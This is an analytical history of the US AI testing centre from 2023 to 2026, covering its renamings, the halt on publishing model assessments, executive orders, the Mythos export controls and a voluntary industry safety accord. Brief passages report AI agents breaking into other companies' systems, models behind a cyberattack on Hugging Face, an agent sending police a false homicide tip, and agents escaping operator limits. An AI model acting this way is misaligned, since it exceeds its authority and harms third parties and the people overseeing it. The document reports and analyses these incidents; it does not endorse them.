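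Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the next health secretary, Joseph Califano. They faulted the experts for overconfidence and for treating whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to everyone as a single decision. They thought the government should have produced the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Califano had by then replaced the CDC's director, David Sencer, who had pressed hardest for the programme.

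## The US AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has yet commissioned a thorough review of the American AI testing centre, as Joseph Califano did for the swine flu programme. The centre's history therefore has to come from official announcements, letters from members of Congress, and press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials. The record is fairly solid up to the end of 2025 and much patchier for 2026.

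### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It directed NIST to write guidelines for safe AI and develop ways to evaluate AI models, but it did not mention a new institute. The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute two days later to carry out those instructions.

The order also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. The institute had no such power of its own and relied on companies' voluntary cooperation from the start.

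Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became the institute's first director in February 2024. That November the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their tests on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published results for OpenAI's o1. Both sets of tests included tasks in biology, hacking and software development.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended companies' duty to report, but the institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it and the revocation did not require the department to close it. A new president can cancel a predecessor's orders with one signature but has to deal separately with bodies that departments created. That may help explain why Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies created by departmental order were less likely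 to be terminated.

### Staff losses and a new name in 2025

Kelly left in early February 2025. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that nobody from the institute would join the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris. Axios then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Many people at the institute were recent hires, so a cut that large could have left it with almost no staff.

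The dismissals that followed in March seem to have been much smaller, and the department does not appear to have published a figure for the institute. The institute kept some of its best-known people, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher, who was still there in July 2026. That month, Transformer reported that many people rated the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

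The institute's priorities began to change before it was renamed. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent new instructions to the institute's outside research partners. The instructions dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on 3 June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* describes this as a new centre replacing the institute, although the centre stayed inside NIST and kept working with the same companies. Lutnick justified the change by complaining that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to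 ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development*.

This complaint did not fit the institute well, since it could not regulate or censor anyone. Lutnick may have been thinking of Biden's wider policy, including the duty to report, but Trump had already revoked that. Lutnick also said the centre would make sure that commercial AI systems met national security standards. He therefore objected to how the previous government had used national security as a justification, but still wanted somebody to test for dangers.

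### The old and new tasks compared

The institute had set out its tasks in the 2023 announcement and later documents, mainly a May 2024 strategy. The U.S. Department of Commerce listed the new tasks in a single document in June 2025.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
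| Developers | Agreements giving access to models before and after release | Voluntary agreements, and a role as industry's main contact in government |
| Guidance | Safety, security, testing and ways to identify AI-made content | Security, and help with industry's voluntary standards |
| Other agencies | A joint task force on national security testing | Joint work on test methods and evaluations with defence, energy, security and science officials |
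| Foreign AI systems | No separate task | Comparing them with American systems and looking for back doors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | A network of AI safety institutes with shared methods | Resisting foreign rules that burden American technology, and seeking dominance of international standards |

Public safety and individual rights were the clearest losses. The new list gave the centre no reason to study, for example, whether a model discriminates against job applicants. The word "demonstrable" also favours dangers that testers can show today over those that more capable models may bring later. But the word leaves some room for interpretation, and the centre's guidance of October 2026 dealt with AI agents that break out of the limits their operators set.

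Much of the technical work stayed the same. The institute had already tested models for cyber and biological risks under Biden, and had set up its task force with the defence, energy and homeland security departments in November 2024.

The centre's aims abroad changed the most. Under Biden, the institute had tried to get other countries' institutes to agree on how to test models. The new list required the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". But in practice it kept working with UK AISI, and the two were still testing models together in July 2026.

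The work on foreign systems gave Republicans a reason to value a centre that Democrats had created. The centre published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In between, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but lagged behind the leading American models.

### What is on record for 2026

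Official sources confirm only some of what happened to the centre in 2026.

| Month | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the directorship | Press reports; the motive comes from unnamed officials |
| May | An announcement of testing agreements disappears from the website | The deletion was visible; unnamed sources say who ordered it |
| June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing assessments of models | Unnamed sources |
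| July | The Gold Eagle programme starts without the Commerce Department | White House announcement |
| July | Chris Fall resigns as director | The Commerce Department confirmed it but gave no reason |
| Autumn | The centre gets its third name | Official web pages |
| October | The White House plans to bring in three of the centre's senior officials | One news site, citing a White House official |
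| November | The centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

Reports differ on basic facts about Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described a change of plan about whom to appoint, and a correction withdrew the story's earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre. Other reports say he already held the job and lost it within days. A Wall Street Journal article, also published by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that the White House abruptly asked him to resign. The article also reported that some officials felt the White House's feud with Anthropic was the reason, though they may have had no part in the decision.

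The announcement that disappeared in May said the centre would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the centre to remove it while they finished an executive order on AI. Removing an announcement does not cancel the agreements, and Financial Express (2026) still listed all three companies as partners of the centre that July. That list may have been based on older information, but there is no report that any of the three stopped cooperating.

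### The instruction to stop publishing

The Journal first reported the publication halt on 9 June 2026. People familiar with the matter said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the executive order Trump had signed the week before. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but said that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was cooperating closely.

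The Journal's sources described a contest over who should judge AI models. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more. Some other officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow companies down, whoever ran it.

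The motive may simply have been that one group of officials wanted control of another's work. In delegation theory, embarrassment is one reason to silence a testing body, but nothing in the article suggests that a test result had embarrassed anyone. The article's sources probably took a side in the dispute, so their account of motives is less reliable than their account of the instruction itself.

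A Republican senator raised the halt before August, the date the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions about it. Ted Budd (2026) of North Carolina wrote to the White House on 26 June and asked it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He praised the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compared with American ones, and thought it should work with the NSA. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, and only copied in Lutnick, whose department contains the centre. Budd evidently thought that the White House was already deciding what the centre could publish.

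### Two assessments that came out in July

The centre published at least two assessments of AI models after the reported instruction. Both concerned Chinese models.

The first was of GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre finished its work on 8 July and published it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's article. The full report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so somebody was still editing it on the day of release. The nine-day delay could mean that officials had to approve the report, or it could be ordinary editing.

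CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it performed similarly to an OpenAI model released about six months earlier, and on cyber tasks it matched an Anthropic model released about four months earlier. In one test, models had to build attacks from known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The centre also used ten such tasks to test GLM-5.2's safeguards, and the model never refused to help.

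The report also contains the best documentary evidence that American companies were still cooperating. The centre measured the capabilities of GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 using versions with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the testers must have had special access. The report published some results for these American models, but only for comparison with a Chinese model.

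The second was NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. It describes the model's weights as still unpublished and due by 27 July, so the two institutes must have worked quickly.

The halt was therefore never complete. Officials may have meant it to cover only American models, or they may have approved some reports case by case. They may also have relaxed it, since the Journal's sources had said it would last only while the government carried out the order. All three explanations fit the known dates. Reports that compare Chinese models with stronger American ones are easier for an American government to publish than reports of faults in its own companies' products.

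Findings on propaganda and censorship disappeared from the centre's reports on Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the centre to study whether these models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. The centre's DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 included such tests. The GLM-5.2 report covers general abilities, hacking, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, but has no section on propaganda or censorship.

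Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this omission in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He also asked the department to justify the publication halt, the deleted announcement and the changes of director. His complaint about propaganda is easier to check because anyone can compare the reports. It is still unclear whether somebody ordered the centre to leave the subject out or a small, rushed staff prioritised cyber tests.

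After July the centre seems to have published no assessment of a named model, at least up to early December. It did publish other work, including guidance on incidents in October, which lists ten voluntary practices for developers. The last, as The Vanguard USA summarises it, is to share details of an incident with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The centre was therefore recommending that companies be more open than the White House was apparently allowing the centre to be.

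In late October, Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI developers, also published a benchmark that the centre had helped to develop. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models and found that they often answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused. The partnership began in February 2025, long before the reported instruction to halt publication, so it was probably not set up to get round the halt.

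### Gold Eagle and the security agencies

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software weaknesses. Companies and agencies increasingly use AI to find these weaknesses. They report them to the government, which checks them, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute the fixes. Trump's June order called for the clearinghouse, and it opened on 14 July 2026.

According to the White House (2026) announcement, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, CISA and the Pentagon created the clearinghouse with industry. The law firm Steptoe's (2026) list of the officials who make up the clearinghouse under the order also includes the national cyber director and the head of the NSA. Neither list includes the Commerce Department or the testing centre.

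This is weaker evidence that the White House was sidelining the centre than it may seem. The centre was not an obvious member of Gold Eagle, because its main job is to test AI models and Gold Eagle mostly deals with faults in other software. But it is odd to leave out the Commerce Department altogether, because the centre's parent agency, NIST, is part of the department and runs the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of such faults.

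In early June the White House published a national security memorandum with a section on threats from AI. The Journal reported that it mentions security officials but not the centre, even though the centre's list of tasks includes assessing those threats.

### Fall's resignation and an acting director

Chris Fall took over as director in April, after Burns. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that he had resigned. A department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

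That explanation is possible, but it came only after Fall had left. Khanna's letter goes beyond the evidence in the other direction. It first says Fall resigned, then cites public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" him. The news reports describe a resignation with no stated reason.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became the centre's acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, and Raman had already been assessing candidates. More than three months later, the Associated Press reported that the job was still open.

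### Ten million or fifteen million dollars

Besides the $10 million a year it gets from Congress, the centre has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for improvements to agencies' technology. Transformer counts half of the loan in each of two years, which brings the centre's 2026 budget to about $15 million. The loan adds to the centre's funds temporarily but does not raise its regular budget.

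This also explains most of the difference between the comparisons with UK AISI. The Associated Press's figure of one-eighth implies a British budget of around $80 million, and Transformer's "almost six times" implies a little under $90 million, so the two sources roughly agree about Britain. A budget of $80 million to $90 million is eight or nine times a US figure of $10 million, and between five and six times one of $15 million.

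The lower ratio is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026, while the higher one better reflects what the two governments have committed to continue. The gap in staff is probably smaller than the gap in funding, since Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people as the US centre. If so, the British institute spends more per employee.

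### The evidence against a simple decline

The centre kept testing. The Journal's sources said in June that it was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer the same in July. These sources are unnamed, but the GLM-5.2 report and the October guidance support them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that NIST based the guidance partly on the centre's experience of running secure tests on frontier models.

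Some influential people also wanted the centre to grow. Kratsios backed more resources for it at a House hearing on 22 July. The Commerce Department had confirmed Fall's resignation two days earlier, and OpenAI had disclosed the day before the hearing that its models were behind a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte cited the attack at the hearing as proof that the centre's work was urgent. An accident can therefore strengthen the case for a testing body, even one without a permanent director. By early November, however, neither the centre's regular budget nor its leadership had improved.

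OpenAI also lobbied for the centre. In early June it published a policy proposal to give the centre more money and responsibilities, and it discussed the centre's importance with administration officials. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the centre could run sophisticated tests and had relationships with the leading companies.

OpenAI had its own reasons to support the centre. The June order gave security agencies a larger part in judging models, and analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if those agencies considered a model risky. The centre was a more comfortable partner than the security agencies because it was civilian, familiar to OpenAI and had no power to delay a release. OpenAI's support is good evidence that the centre's tests were useful to developers, but weaker evidence on whether the centre was an effective check on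 them.

Transformer concluded in July that nobody was threatening the centre's existence but that the administration had sidelined it. That judgement fits the evidence better than steady decline does, because the centre lost influence over decisions and much of its freedom to publish but kept its regular budget, its access to models and at least some of its experts.

### A third name and a move towards the White House

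The centre got its third name in autumn 2026, soon after Trump's order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence". NIST's web page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), was last changed on 30 September. By 12 October news reports were using the centre's new name. The timing suggests that the centre changed its name to comply with a government-wide order, whereas in 2025 Lutnick had singled it out for renaming.

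The plan to bring three of the centre's senior officials to the White House is a more substantial change, and each side explains it in a way that favours itself. According to The Information, as relayed by Reuters, a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier, around April, to manage the centre jointly with his department. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the department.

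Under the plan, the three officials would report to Kratsios, who had asked Congress for more resources for the centre, and Cairncross, who had reportedly told it to stop publishing.

The Associated Press (AP) report of 8 November partly supports The Information's account, although the AP's sources described the arrangement as informal. Neither report shows that the three officials had formally changed jobs. The AP also calls the centre an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. This overstates the centre's independence, because no law prevents the commerce secretary or the White House from directing its work.

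### News after 8 November

Cairncross left the administration later in November, according to Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Official Kirsten Davies Named New US National Cyber Director*. Al-Ahed is a partisan Lebanese outlet and was relaying an Axios report, so the details may be unreliable. The article gives two conflicting explanations for his departure, neither related to the testing centre. If he has left, the centre has lost one of its two prospective supervisors, who was also the official most closely linked to the publication halt. His successor, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer.

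According to the same article, Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. By Lewis's estimates, the end of one-party control should make the centre less likely to be abolished from January 2027 onwards. But the White House did not need Congress for any of the changes it reportedly made to the centre in 2026, so the election may not protect the centre's freedom to publish or its choice of director.

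On 24 November the centre published draft guidance on how to test for "uplift", which is how much an AI system helps people do something, such as making a dangerous chemical, beyond what they could manage without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Because the guidance is about how to run tests, it does not show that the centre can again publish assessments of particular models.

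In early December the administration's Super Intelligence Force met AI companies to discuss the voluntary safety accord the companies had signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping to the accord. The government's testers have no role in these arrangements.

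## What US leaders claimed about AI, and what followed

American leaders made large claims about AI during the two years in which the US testing centre changed its name twice and lost much of its freedom to publish. Some of these claims may have changed the centre, while others may only have come from the same people or worries as the decisions about it. The methods of the survival studies don't help with one centre and a handful of decisions, so each decision needs to be examined separately.

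### How process tracing works

Political scientists use process tracing to study single cases. The researcher lists the possible causes of a decision, works out what evidence each would have left, and checks whether that evidence exists. In 1997 Stephen Van Evera named the tests involved. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out. For example, a speech in June cannot have caused a dismissal in April. Passing the test proves little, because many events precede any dismissal. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the explanation were true, such as a memo in which an official orders the dismissal because of the speech. The absence of such a memo also proves little, since officials rarely write them.

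Both tests rest on probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks a leader's speech and a turf dispute are equally likely to have cost a director his job. A journalist then finds an email in which a White House official complains that nobody consulted him about the appointment. If the chance of such an email is 60 per cent after a turf dispute and 20 per cent after a speech, the odds on the turf dispute rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. If the email were equally likely either way, the odds would stay at 1:1, however damning it looked. Much of the evidence about the American centre fits competing explanations equally well.

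| Claim or dispute | Decision that followed | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's Paris speech, 11 February 2025 | New name and priorities, 3 June 2025 | A change of policy already under way |
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products, 27 February 2026 | Collin Burns's removal, April 2026 | A turf dispute; a conflict of interest |
| Alarm over Claude Mythos, from April 2026 | Executive order, 2 June 2026; publication halt, reported 9 June | Company lobbying; a turf dispute |
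| The "Super Intelligence" order, 29 September 2026 | New name, in use by 12 October; new reporting line, reported in October | An older plan; public opinion |

### Vance in Paris and the 2025 renaming

Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and promised to keep American AI from becoming a tool of censorship. Sixteen weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute and also complained about censorship and regulation.

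Lutnick would probably have made the same complaints even if Vance had not given his speech, because both men worked for a president who had campaigned on scrapping Biden's approach. Vance spoke first and their arguments match, but he was describing a policy that already existed. Before the speech, Trump had revoked Biden's order and, on 23 January, signed a replacement that promised to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The institute's director had also left by then.

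Company lobbying is a poor explanation for the renaming. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress to write the institute into law, which may help explain why it survived. Security needs fit the new task list, which emphasises cyberattacks and weapons, but they didn't require a new name. The speech probably accompanied the change more than it caused it, though officials may have learned from it to avoid the word "safety". About a month after the speech, *Wired* reported that NIST had dropped "AI safety" from the skills it wanted in its research partners.

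### The quarrel with Anthropic and Burns's removal

The administration also had a narrower dispute with one company, Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within about two months the White House forced out Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's director.

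The timing, his career and the unnamed officials who blamed the feud all point the same way. One rival explanation is that he would have supervised tests of his former employer's models. Yet Paul Christiano, who had once worked at OpenAI, stayed on as the centre's head of AI safety, so experience at a company that the centre tested was no bar in itself. (Christiano had left OpenAI years earlier, which makes the comparison imperfect.)

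A turf dispute is harder to rule out. A Commerce official said Lutnick was inviting two White House officials to help run the centre at about the time Burns lost his job. The White House may have objected as much to not having chosen the director as to his background. Both could be true, since officials who disliked Anthropic had more reason to want a veto. No document or named witness has settled the matter, so the feud is a probable but unproven cause. Leaders' claims about the power of AI seem to have had nothing to do with Burns's removal.

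### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration, which had mocked worries about AI safety, now had to consider what such a model could do to banks and power companies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI".

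In late May the White House invited the heads of AI companies to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an executive order. It abruptly cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had already left his post, lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a regulatory "blocker" to threaten America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical order.

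Comparing the draft order with the final one helps to show what the lobbying achieved. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners, and the final order reduced this to 30. Both versions barred mandatory licensing, so the overnight campaign cannot have added that provision, though earlier lobbying might have. Trump soon signed most of what he had objected to, so his remark about China seems more like a stated reason for the delay than its actual cause.

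### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the June order, No. 14409, treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.

The NSA uses that benchmark to decide whether a volunteered model is a covered frontier model. If it is, the government can examine it for up to 30 days. Selected partners then get access before the public does, so that a power company, for example, can use the model to find and repair its own weaknesses. The order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

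Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training models to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests are good or whether the NSA applies the same threshold to every company. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A company could hand over its model and learn very little about why the model had crossed the threshold.

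Some critics thought the order did too little, while others thought it gave officials too much power. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who said a voluntary scheme did "almost nothing to protect Americans", and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who called the idea that it was voluntary a fiction. Thierer feared that such an open-ended order would let officials extend their control over AI, perhaps even over what models output.

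The halt in the centre's publications became public a week after the signing. The order's published terms did not require the halt, but the order moved the assessment of cyber capabilities into a classified process, and *The Wall Street Journal*'s sources said the halt would last while the government carried out the order. This is close to conclusive evidence that the two are linked, although it depends on unnamed sources.

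The struggle over who should judge AI models explains the halted reports better than security does. Security is a good reason to withhold details of how well American models can hack, but officials stopped whole reports when they could have removed the dangerous passages. The centre also published hacking scores for a Chinese model in July, alongside American scores. Most likely, alarm over Mythos led to the order, and officials who wanted control of testing then used it to silence the centre. Neither step depended on Trump's claims about the race with China.

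### The export restriction on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order based on voluntary cooperation, Lutnick sent Anthropic a binding "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

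Reuters obtained the letter. Its main argument, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so lawyers had to work from Anthropic's description.

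The testing centre existed to inform decisions like this one. It seems to have tested the model only days before, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Yet Transformer attributes the decision to a competition for influence over the president among Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick, who signed the letter, apparently had less influence. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, apparently after the models had gone offline. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

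The department first let certain trusted partners use the models, then lifted all the controls. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick says the department based the decision to lift them on an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks that a technology will reach people it is not meant for. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, did the evaluation.

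The feud with Anthropic is an obvious possible explanation here too, but it cannot be the whole one, because the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. Still, OpenAI only had to wait, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that people were already using. A real fear of foreign spies would explain why the government acted, but not why it gave so little weight to its own test results, unless officials relied on them more than Transformer's sources knew.

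### The order that renamed AI

By the autumn, Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising such concerns. He was using a new name for AI by 23 September, when Defense One published an explanation of it.

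On 29 September Donald Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House and told them, "We have a very big lead", according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. Hours later he signed Executive Order 14434. Its text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, directs federal agencies to use the new term and not to acknowledge the old one. Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording.

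The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for now. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so an ordinary spam filter can count as Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the order changes very little for now, since it imposes no duties or penalties on them.

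Its opening section makes bolder claims, including that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term artificial intelligence first came into use. It would be more accurate to say that AI is catching up with what its founders wanted. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and they hoped to make machines that would use language, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

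The order also credits AI with making the impossible possible in science, medicine and "nearly every other domain". This claim is better supported in some fields than in others. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond writes that models that struggled with basic arithmetic in April 2023 now make mathematical discoveries he considers worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest prizes. The claim is also well supported in hacking. In the testing centre's July report, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent at building attacks on part of the Chrome browser.

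Evidence of reliability was much weaker. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. There was still no standard way to test whether agents act safely. The order cites no test or study and does not mention AI's hacking ability, which had alarmed the same administration that spring.

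Hammond defends the new term by reserving it for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways. That use is sensible, but it excludes most of what the order covers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known definition is stricter, requiring an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Even Hammond writes only that AI "may soon" reach that level.

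### The missing definition

The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president a proposed legal definition that would reflect these claims about capability. No proposal seems to have become public by early December. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, as Arnold & Porter notes.

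A new definition could matter more than the new name because it might change which systems fall under laws that now refer to artificial intelligence. But only Congress can enact it. Democrats will control both houses from January, with a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

On the day of the deadline, Trump instead announced in a post that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. He was annoyed that a Fox News journalist had used the old term. *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the post. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors and has no authority over the words television presenters use. In October, Trump had called people who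 use the old term "THE ENEMY", again without naming a penalty.

### The centre's new name and its new supervisors

The new wording is the clearest case of a leader's claim causing a change at the testing centre. The order required it, and the next day NIST updated its AI page. It also posted a notice explaining that it was changing its language as directed. The National Science Foundation, which funds research, now has a page called "Super Intelligence" too, which an explanation specific to the centre, such as a wish to weaken safety testing, could not account for. The new wording was also one of the least important effects of any claim, since most of the centre's tasks stayed the same.

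If the Commerce official's account is right, the planned reporting line to the White House goes back to Lutnick's invitation around April, about five months before the order. In that case, the September claims cannot have started the plan, although they may have sped it up. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI. If the White House wanted to look in control, it might well have brought the testers closer. The official explanation, poor coordination with the Commerce Department, also fits these facts.

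Public opinion explains the new name better than it explains the reporting line. Hindustan Times describes the renaming as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. If the administration had been following voters on safety, it would have strengthened the testing centre. Instead it changed the name, which was much easier. That does not seem to have satisfied voters. In a November NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

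### Self-policing under the White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises about frontier models. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

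Arnold & Porter describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models, in training and in use, for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it again, and independent board members receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Suppose the monitoring is late to detect a model in training that is probing another company's server. The internal team should ask why, the auditor should test whether the alarm would come sooner next time, and the directors should make sure the company pays for the repair.

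All four layers belong to the company or work for it. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance, and that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Arnold & Porter warns that a company that signed the accord and breaks its promises could still face a case for deceptive practices, or action by the SEC if it has misled its shareholders. The accord says it may make sense to put the four layers into law "over time".

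The closest precedent is the set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done to keep them. The average score was a little over half of the available points overall, and 17 per cent for protecting model weights from theft. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest. Outsiders will have the same difficulty under the accord.

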